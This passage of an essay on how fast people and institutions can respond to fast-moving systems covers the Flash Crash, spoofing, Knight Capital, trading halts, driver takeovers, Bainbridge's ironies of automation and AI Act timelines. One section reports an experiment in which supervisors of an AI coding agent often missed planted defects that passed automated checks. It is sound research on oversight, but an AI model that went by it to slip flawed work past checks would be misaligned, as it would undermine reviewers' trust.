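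The breakdown began more than three minutes after the price started to plunge, so it can't explain the start of the crash, though it may have made the final drop worse. The gaps might also have been a result of the crash, since prices on different exchanges can easily diverge when they are moving fast. In the published article, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

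Aldrich and colleagues offer an explanation for the breakdown that has little to do with speed. Signals between Chicago and the stock exchanges arrived normally until the pause. But the arbitrageurs had been buying E-minis and selling SPY for several minutes without a chance to reverse any of those trades, and they may have reached their risk limits.

### The spoofing case

Five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with spoofing, or placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they go through. His program placed four to six very large sell orders, each a few steps above the best price on offer. As the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, so they stayed visible to everyone but almost never went through. According to an FBI agent's sworn statement, *United States of America v. Navinder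 Singh Sarao* (LaBerta, 2015), Sarao had asked a software company for a "cancel if close function" in 2009.

The orders made it look as though many people wanted to sell, which could lower the price and let Sarao profit from the fall. According to the CFTC (2015), his program ran for more than two hours before the crash on 6 May and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price. The agency alleged only that he had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

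Aldrich and colleagues tested how much such orders could move the price by comparing changes in the order book with the price over the next five seconds on 34 days. Adding 2,400 contracts, Sarao's typical amount, at the levels he used lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), whereas the price fell about 500 basis points on 6 May. The researchers concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, though they could not rule out that other programs had reacted to the orders in some unusual way. Sarao's record also suggests that his orders were unlikely to be the cause. The CFTC alleged that he had used the program on more than 400 days, and crashes occurred on almost none of them.

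### Which parts needed machine speed

The fund's sale did not need machine speed, since a human broker could have followed the same rule of selling 9% of the previous minute's volume. A broker would probably have stopped to ask questions after a 3% fall in four minutes. A minimum price in the program's instructions would have served the same purpose without slowing the program down.

The fall in the final 15 seconds before the trading pause depended on automated speed. People could not have passed 27,000 contracts among themselves in that time, and at human speed the price could hardly have fallen so far before more buyers arrived. Sarao's scheme also depended on moving and cancelling large orders very quickly, but it probably mattered little to the crash.

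Fast trading was not enough by itself to cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared it with 9 August 2011, another nervous day, when traders sent the Chicago exchange a record number of messages about the E-mini. The price moved similarly that afternoon but did not plunge suddenly. In their computer simulation of the market, the chance of a flash crash depended on the ratio of fast traders to slower investors.

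The second wave depended more on automation than on speed. A person handling a small investor's order would have questioned a price of one cent for an Accenture share, but the exchanges' computers matched the order with the only quote left.

Speed mattered most because it left potential buyers too little time to respond. Many investors were willing to pay close to the old prices, since they were doing so again by 3:00 p.m. But they needed several minutes to decide that bad news had not caused the fall, and the price had dropped 5% in less than five minutes.

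## 2011 to 2025: Knight Capital, trading halts and tests of whether speed was to blame

In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted a rule for brokers whose computers send orders directly to exchanges. Each broker had to set a limit on its total exposure in advance, and its systems had to block any orders that would exceed it. The rule began to take effect in July 2011. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital ran for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

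### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the loss to software the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. An old router function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router's code without testing Power Peg again, so nobody found out that Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete.

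In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician left one of the router's eight servers out of the update. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

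On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had traded all the shares that customers wanted. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back. In 37 of these companies, the share price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

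### Which part of the response failed

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. One of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff at the firm first noticed the problem at the opening, as a very large position built up in one account. Most of the delay after that came from working out what was happening. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. Their monitoring tool also lagged when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate reports.

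Technicians tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. It was natural to suspect code that was new that morning, but removing it made things worse, because orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The new code had kept an old fault from taking effect, which is a good example of what Perrow called interactive complexity.

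Disconnecting the router from the market did not require understanding the fault. But Knight had no procedure for such incidents, and the SEC found that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without it, they tried to repair the router before stopping it.

Speed clearly mattered in Knight Capital's loss, which averaged about $10 million a minute. One firm's error was enough to cause it, and there was no positive feedback loop, because the unwanted trades did not cause more unwanted trades. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one trade every ten seconds, would have made 270 trades in 45 minutes.

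A working $2 million limit would have stopped the router almost at once, because the unwanted positions were growing by an average of $2.5 million a second. The account they were filling had a limit of that size, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of another group's trading strategies. It had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, but it fixed only the system involved. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the 2010 rule, according to the SEC (2013).

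### Price jumps too fast for people

Knight's software was faulty. A more worrying possibility is that trading programs could cause crashes while working as intended, too fast for anyone to step in. The strongest evidence for this came from *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), a version of which appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2013.

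They searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. To count as a crash, a price had to fall at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was a rise that met the same criteria. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, more than ten per trading day.

Jumps that lasted more than a second followed a power law, in which larger moves are rarer, as researchers also find in price changes over longer periods. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter jumps, the pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They say a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. They concluded that below these durations the market shifts from a mixture of people and machines to an "all-machine phase".

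They also modeled why machines alone might cause more jumps. Each trader in the model looks at the last *m* price moves and chooses one of 2^(*m*+1) strategies for responding to them. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so *m* is small and there are few strategies to choose from. Many programs therefore end up using the same strategy and buying or selling together.

If 1,000 traders look back 13 moves, they have 16,384 strategies to choose from and seldom pick the same one. The model's formula gives a typical price swing of about 31 units. If they look back only three moves, they have just 16 strategies, and the swing is between 144 and 204 units. In this model, speed increases price swings indirectly, by making traders more alike.

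The evidence for the all-machine phase is also indirect. Johnson and colleagues knew how long each jump lasted but not who was trading. They accepted that other explanations were possible and that testing them could require data on traders' identities. A short crash doesn't require a fast decision. A person can spend an hour deciding to sell, and the exchange's computers will then carry out the sale in milliseconds.

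### One large order

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, found that many of the jumps came from single orders of this kind. They studied 5,140 jumps in four volatile months, September to November 2008 and May 2010, using Johnson and colleagues' definition.

American shares trade on many exchanges. A rule protects the best price on each exchange, so a seller can't normally ignore a better price elsewhere, but it doesn't protect the second-best price. A trader can use a sweep order to sell at the best price on every exchange at once and then sell the rest on a single exchange.

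Suppose two exchanges each have a buyer for 100 shares at $50. On exchange A, the next buyers want 100 shares each at $49.95, $49.90 and so on down. On exchange B, the next buyer wants 5,000 shares at $49.99. A trader with 1,200 shares to sell fills both $50 orders and sends the other 1,000 shares to exchange A. The price there falls ten times in a row, to $49.50. This 1% fall counts as a crash, although the buyer on exchange B would have bought all 1,000 shares at $49.99.

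Golub and colleagues traced 68% of the jumps to sweep orders and 5% to a similar effect of automatic routing. They could not classify the rest. In one case, shares in the bank Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and recovered immediately. Of the 58 trades, 57 were part of a sweep. Golub and colleagues blamed the market's rules and its division into many exchanges. They still suspected that high-frequency traders sent the sweep orders, because ordinary investors have no access to them, but they had no data on who the senders were.

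Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, used a different test for large orders. A crash caused by one large order should lower the best price on offer in a single big step, while a crash caused by many fast programs reacting to each other should lower it in small steps. Of the 5,529 jumps they examined in large American shares in 2007 and 2008, about 60% included a single step of at least 0.5%, and more than 40% included one big enough to meet the 0.8% threshold by itself.

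Gaps between the prices at which people were waiting to trade also mattered. In 2008 Goldman Sachs had 124 jumps and Apple had nine. Apple's shares had buyers and sellers waiting at nearly every price, while Goldman's had many gaps, so an order of the same size would have moved Goldman's price further.

Braun and colleagues concluded that people, as well as fast programs, could cause most of these events. This does not show that people did cause them, since programs also send large orders. The timestamps in their data were accurate only to the second, so they had to space out the trades within each second artificially.

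### The 2014 and 2021 study

The same research group later used much more precise data. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with 81 companies in both samples. Times were accurate to the millisecond in 2014 and to the nanosecond in 2021.

They found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Raising the time limit from 1.5 to 2 seconds increased the count by less than 12% in either year. The jumps came in clusters, with 492 on 28 January 2021 alone, 444 of them in American Airlines. Henrichs and colleagues attributed that month's increase to a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces people who had bet on a fall to buy shares, which raises the price further.

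The table compares these figures with the earlier study. The samples differ, so the rates are only rough.

| Period | Shares | Jumps | Jumps per share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| 2014 | 100 | 526 | 5.3 |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,461 | 14.6 |
| 2021, without American Airlines on 28 January | 100 | 1,017 | 10.2 |

The rate was about the same in 2014 as in 2007–2008, although one would expect it to have risen if faster trading were the main cause. This is weak evidence, because the earlier period included the worst of a financial crisis.

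Henrichs and colleagues argue that the main cause was a lack of liquidity, for several reasons:

- In all the years studied, between 40% and 62% of jumps included a single step of more than 0.5% in the best price.
- The largest steps tended to follow small amounts of trading, so they probably happened because few orders were waiting.
- The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, widened before the jumps began. A wide spread is a sign of low liquidity.
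- Most jumps came just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or just after it closed at 4 p.m., when liquidity is building up or draining away and traders cancel many orders.

They suggest that traders cancel orders, leaving gaps, and that someone's order then falls through a gap. A high-frequency trader, a slower program or a person could cancel the orders or place the one that falls through, so on this account it does not matter which did.

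The data can't settle the matter. They contain no traders' identities and only the best prices, so the cancelled orders are inferred, and Henrichs and colleagues call for studies with full order data. The averages cover only the periods around jumps, so they don't show how often spreads widened without a jump following. Machines already did much of the trading in 2007, so the study has no period of mostly human trading for comparison.

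The evidence on spreads also conflicts with the earlier work by Golub and colleagues, who found that spreads were stable in the minute before a jump, averaging about 0.24%, and widened only afterwards. Both findings could be right, because Henrichs and colleagues measured the run-up by counting 400 changes in the spread, which could all happen very quickly in a busy share.

Speed could still be to blame in that case. If liquidity disappears within a fraction of a second, fast programs probably removed it, even if a person sent the order that made the price jump. Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, suggest something similar for crashes that hit several shares at once. They studied 300 shares on the Nasdaq exchange from 2017 to 2020. Crashes in one or two shares mostly involved thinly traded companies, but those in more than about five often involved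 very liquid ones, such as Apple and Microsoft. Turiel and Aste suspect that firms trading many shares withdrew from all of them together, but they did not show this.

These studies weaken the claim that most very short crashes come from machines reacting to each other, but they don't rule out that machines make the market thin enough for such crashes to happen.

### How modern trading halts work

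American exchanges have two kinds of automatic halt, one for individual stocks and one for the whole market. The exchanges introduced the halt for individual stocks in stages in 2013, according to an SEC staff paper. It keeps trades within a price band, which for most large companies extends 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. The band is twice as wide near the close, as it was in the first 15 minutes of the day until February 2020. Trading in a stock pauses everywhere for at least five minutes if its best selling price stays at the bottom of the band, or its best buying price stays at the top, for more than 15 seconds.

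The band blocks bad prices at machine speed, and the pause then gives people time to respond. A band like this would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture during the Flash Crash. But it has no effect on most of the jumps that Johnson and colleagues counted, because a 0.8% move is well inside the band.

Before 3:25 p.m., trading stops across the market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If the index falls 20% at any time, the market closes for the day.

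These thresholds have changed several times. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and financial firms, gives the history. On 27 October 1997 a 4.5% fall in the Dow triggered the first halt since the system began in 1988. When trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow quickly fell to the next threshold, and the market closed for the day. SEC staff found little sign that buyers had been running out and said the thresholds were too low. Exchanges raised the first threshold to 10% in 1998. The Flash Crash stopped just short of that, and in 2012 they lowered it to 7%.

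### 24 August 2015

Prices fell sharply before the market opened on Monday 24 August 2015. The New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late because its staff still opened them partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 a.m. it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there.

The index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not opened, just as it had in October 1987. According to an SEC staff note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the published index fell only 5.2%, while the same shares were down 8% at live prices. The market-wide halt therefore didn't take effect.

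The single-share halts stopped trading 1,278 times on August 24. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns. If the fund gets too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares. That morning they often couldn't see what the shares were worth or be sure they could trade them, so many stopped doing this. Some funds traded more than 40% away from the value of their holdings, according to ThinkAdvisor's *How Exchange Rules Can Ease Turbulent Markets* (2017).

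One Guggenheim fund traded below $50 while its holdings never fell below $71 a share, according to an analyst's estimate in InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs*. Exchanges halted trading in the fund ten times, and for about an hour it traded only in bursts of 15 to 30 seconds.

The bands also made it easier for prices to fall than to recover. Before 9:45 a large fund's price could fall by up to 10% before a pause, so it could drop from $71 to below $50 in four steps. After 9:45 the band was 5%, and getting back to $71 took eight steps, or 40 minutes with a five-minute pause at each step.

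The halts didn't start the trouble, however. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) compared 926 funds. The quarter of funds with the largest surges in trading were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter with the largest drops in liquidity were five times as likely as the quarter with the smallest. Late openings can't explain everything either, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

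According to another paper that Hedge Fund Alpha republished, the exchanges had designed the bands for trouble in one share, such as a mistyped order, and had not expected hundreds of pauses at once. About six months later, the New York Stock Exchange scrapped the rule that had let its market makers open trading in shares on volatile days without first publishing price indications.

### March 2020

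The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Each time the S&P 500 had fallen 7%.

| Date | Trading halted at | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the index's shares had traded. The stock exchanges' systems halted more than 9,000 securities automatically, but staff at the Chicago futures exchange waited for word on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute, during which roughly 4,400 contracts traded.

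The Working Group found that prices became less volatile once trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members ran the system or traded on it, and volatility tends to fall after an extreme moment with or without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which tried to isolate the effect of the halts, found more mixed results. Volatility and spreads rose immediately after trading resumed, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

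A common worry is that a halt acts as a magnet, because people sell early to avoid being trapped when trading stops. In 2016 an advisory group to the SEC cited signs of this in China, where selling had intensified as the market neared a 7% limit. The Working Group found no such effect in March 2020. On 11 March the index fell 6.1% and then rose without reaching the first threshold, and on the four days with halts it never reached the second threshold, though five days are too few to settle the question.

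### When a pause helps

The feedback formula from the 1987 crash helps explain this mixed record. In that formula, a price fall keeps growing when there are too few buyers for the sales it triggers, so a pause works if it brings in more buyers before trading resumes. The five-second pause in Chicago in 2010 probably did this, partly because buyers could still see the prices of related shares.

In August 2015, pauses and late openings in individual stocks drove away buyers of exchange-traded funds. Arbitrageurs normally kept the funds' prices in line with those of the shares they held, but they needed live share prices to do so. Halting the whole market avoids this problem because trading in the funds and the shares stops together. After March 2020, the futures exchange agreed to reopen five minutes before the stock market following a halt, so that investors would have some prices to go by.

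A trading halt can't remove the reason prices are falling. In March 2020 the news was bad, and on all four days with market-wide halts, prices kept falling after trading resumed. Such halts also don't help much with an error inside a single firm, like Knight's.

In 2026 the SEC extended these rules by approving price bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges expected to begin on 6 December, according to another SEC document. The bands would apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. They can block an extreme price at any hour, but few American investors will be awake at 3 a.m. to buy.

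## 2011 to 2026: how long people, firms, courts and regulators take to respond

American regulators approved price bands for individual stocks two years after the Flash Crash, and the exchanges began using them about a year later. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) calls delays of this kind the pacing problem. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that the gap is widening because computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react in recent decades.

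One of his examples is American air-quality law. Congress tied its requirements for cutting ozone pollution to the ozone standard then in force, and in the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Congress did not specify what would happen to the requirements when the standard changed. Fast technology had little to do with this mistake, since Congress had ordered the updates itself.

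In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a related difficulty. People can easily change a technology early on, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). One reason is that people and institutions have adjusted to the technology by then. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how those with an interest in keeping a technology obstruct efforts to control it.

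Collingridge's dilemma can arise even with a technology that works slowly, as long as it spreads faster than people learn about its effects. In terms of the condition for control, people take a long time to understand the problem, and *T* runs out when the technology is too entrenched to change.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasts could solve this dilemma. He advised choosing technologies that people can correct later, by keeping several options open, tolerating errors and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Much of this is slack in Perrow's sense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work.

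Writers still use both ideas. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026) applies them to AI and contrasts its exponential growth with institutions that change linearly. That contrast is only illustrative, but researchers have timed some of the people and institutions involved, and their responses range from a quarter of a second to more than seven years.

### Reacting and taking over

The simplest response is to press a button on seeing a signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults in New Zealand click a mouse whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, including about 131 to detect the target and about 18 of equipment delay. Other large studies found averages of up to 397 milliseconds, perhaps partly because their computers added longer delays.

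These people had practised, knew the next target would appear within two seconds and had nothing else to do. Their reaction time is therefore close to the best people can manage, but it is still about 30 times the 7 or 8 milliseconds that share orders took to respond to Chicago prices in 2010.

People take longer when they first have to stop doing something else. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may watch a video until the car signals them to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure response time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate turn of the wheel or press of the brake. In one analysis of published studies, covering 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for single studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another analysis,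 of 1,143 cases reported by manufacturers, the average works out at 1.14 seconds.

Some drivers respond much more slowly than average, so Liang and colleagues warn against designing cars around the average response time. A very early request to take over doesn't solve the problem either, because drivers may think it is a false alarm.

Drivers can also act before they understand the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning and most safely with seven. They were most aware of their surroundings with 16 to 30 seconds.

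Real cars may give drivers much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes tests in which two cars reached the limits of their automation and drifted out of their lanes. They warned their drivers 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, so an average driver would have responded about two seconds too late. If the warnings had come five seconds earlier, most drivers could have coped at the same road speed. The designers largely determined the size of this speed gap by choosing when the car would warn the driver.

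### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Before people can take over, they have to notice that something is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this is hard. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, a figure from laboratory studies that were already decades old. Alarms can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

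Taking over from an automatic system requires knowledge that people build up slowly. Operators who ran a plant by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency hasn't had that time. Skills also fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target, as Wiener's factory owner would if he acted on old stock reports.

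Bainbridge also pointed out that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, even a well-trained supervisor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Her advice depended on how much time people have to respond to a failure. If they can safely leave the process alone for several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut it down themselves. With slightly less time, they can use well-drilled responses to gain a few minutes. If the process fails within seconds, the response has to be automatic. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

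A recent experiment suggests that supervising AI agents raises similar difficulties. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

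Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on the repair, so the difference overstates how much time careful checking adds.

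In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit Bainbridge's view that people stop checking when a machine works well. Participants who often used AI agents did no better than the others.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising weakens the abilities a supervisor needs. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment was too short to test this. Bainbridge also worried about skills fading from disuse, and thought the automated plants of her day relied on what their operators had learned running them by hand.

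These failures of attention come mainly from the machine's reliability. People also get bored watching a slow machine that hardly ever fails. But a fast machine does more damage while nobody is paying attention.

### Firms

Firms can take weeks to notice a problem that someone is trying to hide. In the break-ins that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time to detect the intruder was 14 days, up from 11 the year before (Mandiant, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). Mandiant attributes the rise largely to intruders who stayed hidden for long periods, often on edge devices, such as the routers that connect a firm's network to the outside world. These devices often lack the usual monitoring. The median excludes break-ins that nobody has found and those that firms caught and handled without Mandiant, so the median for all break-ins could be higher or lower.

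Firms can also be slow to fix a problem they know about. In 2001 most owners of machines vulnerable to the Code Red worm took more than five weeks to install Microsoft's patch, even though the worm was in the news for the last two of those weeks.

Firms rarely publish how long they take to authorise a shutdown, but two trading cases from the previous section show how much the time can vary. In March 2020, staff at the Chicago futures exchange, who were waiting on a conference call for the instruction to stop, took about a minute. Knight Capital's staff, who had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, took 45 minutes.

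### Courts

Courts can issue temporary orders very quickly. On 17 April 2015, the CFTC filed a sealed civil complaint accusing the London trader Navinder Sarao of spoofing. That day a federal judge in Illinois froze his assets and barred him from destroying documents. British police arrested him on 21 April, and the court set a hearing for 1 May on whether to order him to stop trading in this way until the case ended.

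Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016, and a judge sentenced him in January 2020, almost ten years after the Flash Crash.

Even so, the longest delay before his arrest came before the courts could respond, because the authorities took almost six years to bring a case. The agency alleged that he had set up his program in June 2009 and was still manipulating prices in April 2015.

### The official response to the Flash Crash

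On the evening of the 6 May 2010 crash, the exchanges used their existing powers to cancel the most extreme trades. The SEC (2010) and the CFTC released their staffs' preliminary findings 12 days later.

On 10 June, after 35 days, the SEC approved the first trading halts for single shares. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it would stop everywhere for the next five. The exchanges had proposed the rule and the SEC had published it for comment within those 35 days. The halts could begin the next day, as a trial until 10 December.

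The regulators could approve the halts before they had a full account of the crash because a pause gives buyers time to return, no matter why the price fell. Their staffs spent almost four more months going through data, interviewing traders and reconstructing the afternoon, and the SEC released their joint report on 1 October, 148 days after the crash.

Widening the trial took longer than starting it. On 30 June the SEC asked for comments on extending it to the 1,000 shares of the Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds. It approved the change 72 days later, on 10 September. That day it also approved clearer rules for cancelling erroneous trades, such as purchases at one cent a share.

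A permanent replacement took much longer. The SEC approved the price bands on 31 May 2012, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). The single-share halts that were supposed to end in December 2010 were still running then. Sarao was arrested almost five years after the crash.

None of these steps could have helped on 6 May, since the crash was over before an official could have called a meeting. Regulators could only try to be ready for the next crash, without knowing when it would come. The next comparable day came in August 2015, when the price bands had been in place for about two years, so by that standard the regulators were fast enough. However, the bands did not work well that day.

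### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, in April 2021. It came into force in August 2024, 39 months later. The draft said little about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and lawmakers added rules for such models while still negotiating the rest. Marchant and colleagues warn in their book that rules often describe a technology as it was before it changed. The AI Act's draft needed updating for this reason before it became law.

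Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. Duties for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, were due a year later. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, largely because the technical standards firms would need were late.

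The first high-risk duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. Lawmakers spent about half of that time agreeing on the law, and the other half is a wait for the duties to take effect. They agreed to extend the wait in only about eight months, which suggests that a fixed deadline leads them to act faster. However, the question was also much smaller, and many firms wanted the extension.

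### Facts, deliberation and waiting

The table lists the response times. The last column is a rough judgement of whether gathering facts, deliberating or waiting took up most of the time.

| Who | Task | Time | Mostly spent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Press a button when a target appears | 0.23 seconds | Facts (seeing the target) |
| Driver | Take back the wheel | 2.7 seconds on average (study averages from 0.7 to 20) | Facts (turning attention to the road) |
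| Programmer | Check an AI agent's code and fix a hidden defect | 10.8 minutes | Facts |
| Plant operator | Get a feel for a process before running it | 15 to 30 minutes | Facts |
| Futures exchange, 2020 | Halt trading by hand | About 1 minute | Waiting for word |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Stop a faulty program | 45 minutes | Facts |
| Firms, 2025 | Detect an intruder | 14 days (median) | Waiting for someone to notice |
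| Server owners, 2001 | Install the Code Red patch | More than 5 weeks for most | Waiting |
| Court, 2015 | Freeze Sarao's assets | Same day | Deliberation |
| Court, 2015–2020 | Sentence Sarao after his arrest | 4 years 9 months | Waiting, mostly after his guilty plea |
| Regulators, 2010 | Approve the first single-share halts | 35 days | Deliberation |
| Regulators, 2010 | Explain the Flash Crash | 148 days | Facts |
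| Regulators, 2010–2012 | Approve price bands | Almost 25 months | Deliberation |
| EU lawmakers, 2021–2024 | Pass the AI Act | 39 months | Deliberation |
| EU, 2024–2028 | Apply its high-risk duties once in force | 40 and 48 months | Waiting |

The longest of these processes, from the AI Act's proposal to the start of its last high-risk duties, takes about a billion times as long as the button press. Control, however, depends on how an institution's response time compares with the growth of the problem. By the 1.44 rule from the section on Wiener, an institution that needs 35 days for each correction can only control a problem that takes more than about 24 days to double.

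The three kinds of time call for different remedies. Better instruments shorten fact-gathering, as a light showing the relief valve's true position would have done at Three Mile Island. They don't help when nobody has got round to installing a patch. Deliberation is the hardest to shorten without losing something, because it includes the time when other people can object.

Some delay is useful, because firms need time to change their products to comply with a new law, and in the AI Act's case someone also had to write the standards. Nobody benefited from the 89 minutes in which Knight's warning emails sat unread.

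### When institutions were quick

The quickest responses in these cases came from people who already had the power to act and had agreed when to use it. The Chicago exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds in 2010 because officials had written the rule years earlier. In 2015 the judge already had the power to freeze assets and needed only evidence that Sarao might move his money. The June 2010 halts fall in between, because the trigger was new but could be approved through the existing procedure for exchange rules, without a new law from Congress.

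A power set up in advance depends on a well-chosen trigger. In 2010 the Dow stopped falling just short of the level that would have triggered a market-wide halt. Triggers also go out of date, as the ozone requirements did.

Marchant and colleagues discuss several ways to make rules faster or easier to change. One is direct final rulemaking, in which an American agency skips the usual round of comments and announces a rule that takes effect shortly afterwards. The agency has to withdraw the rule if anyone objects, so the method suits minor wording changes but is nearly useless for contested rules, which probably include most rules for a powerful new technology.

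Another is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date so that lawmakers have to review it. They can then act early, while they still know little, and correct the rule when they know more. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions. But lawmakers often renew such laws without much thought.

### The case for slowness

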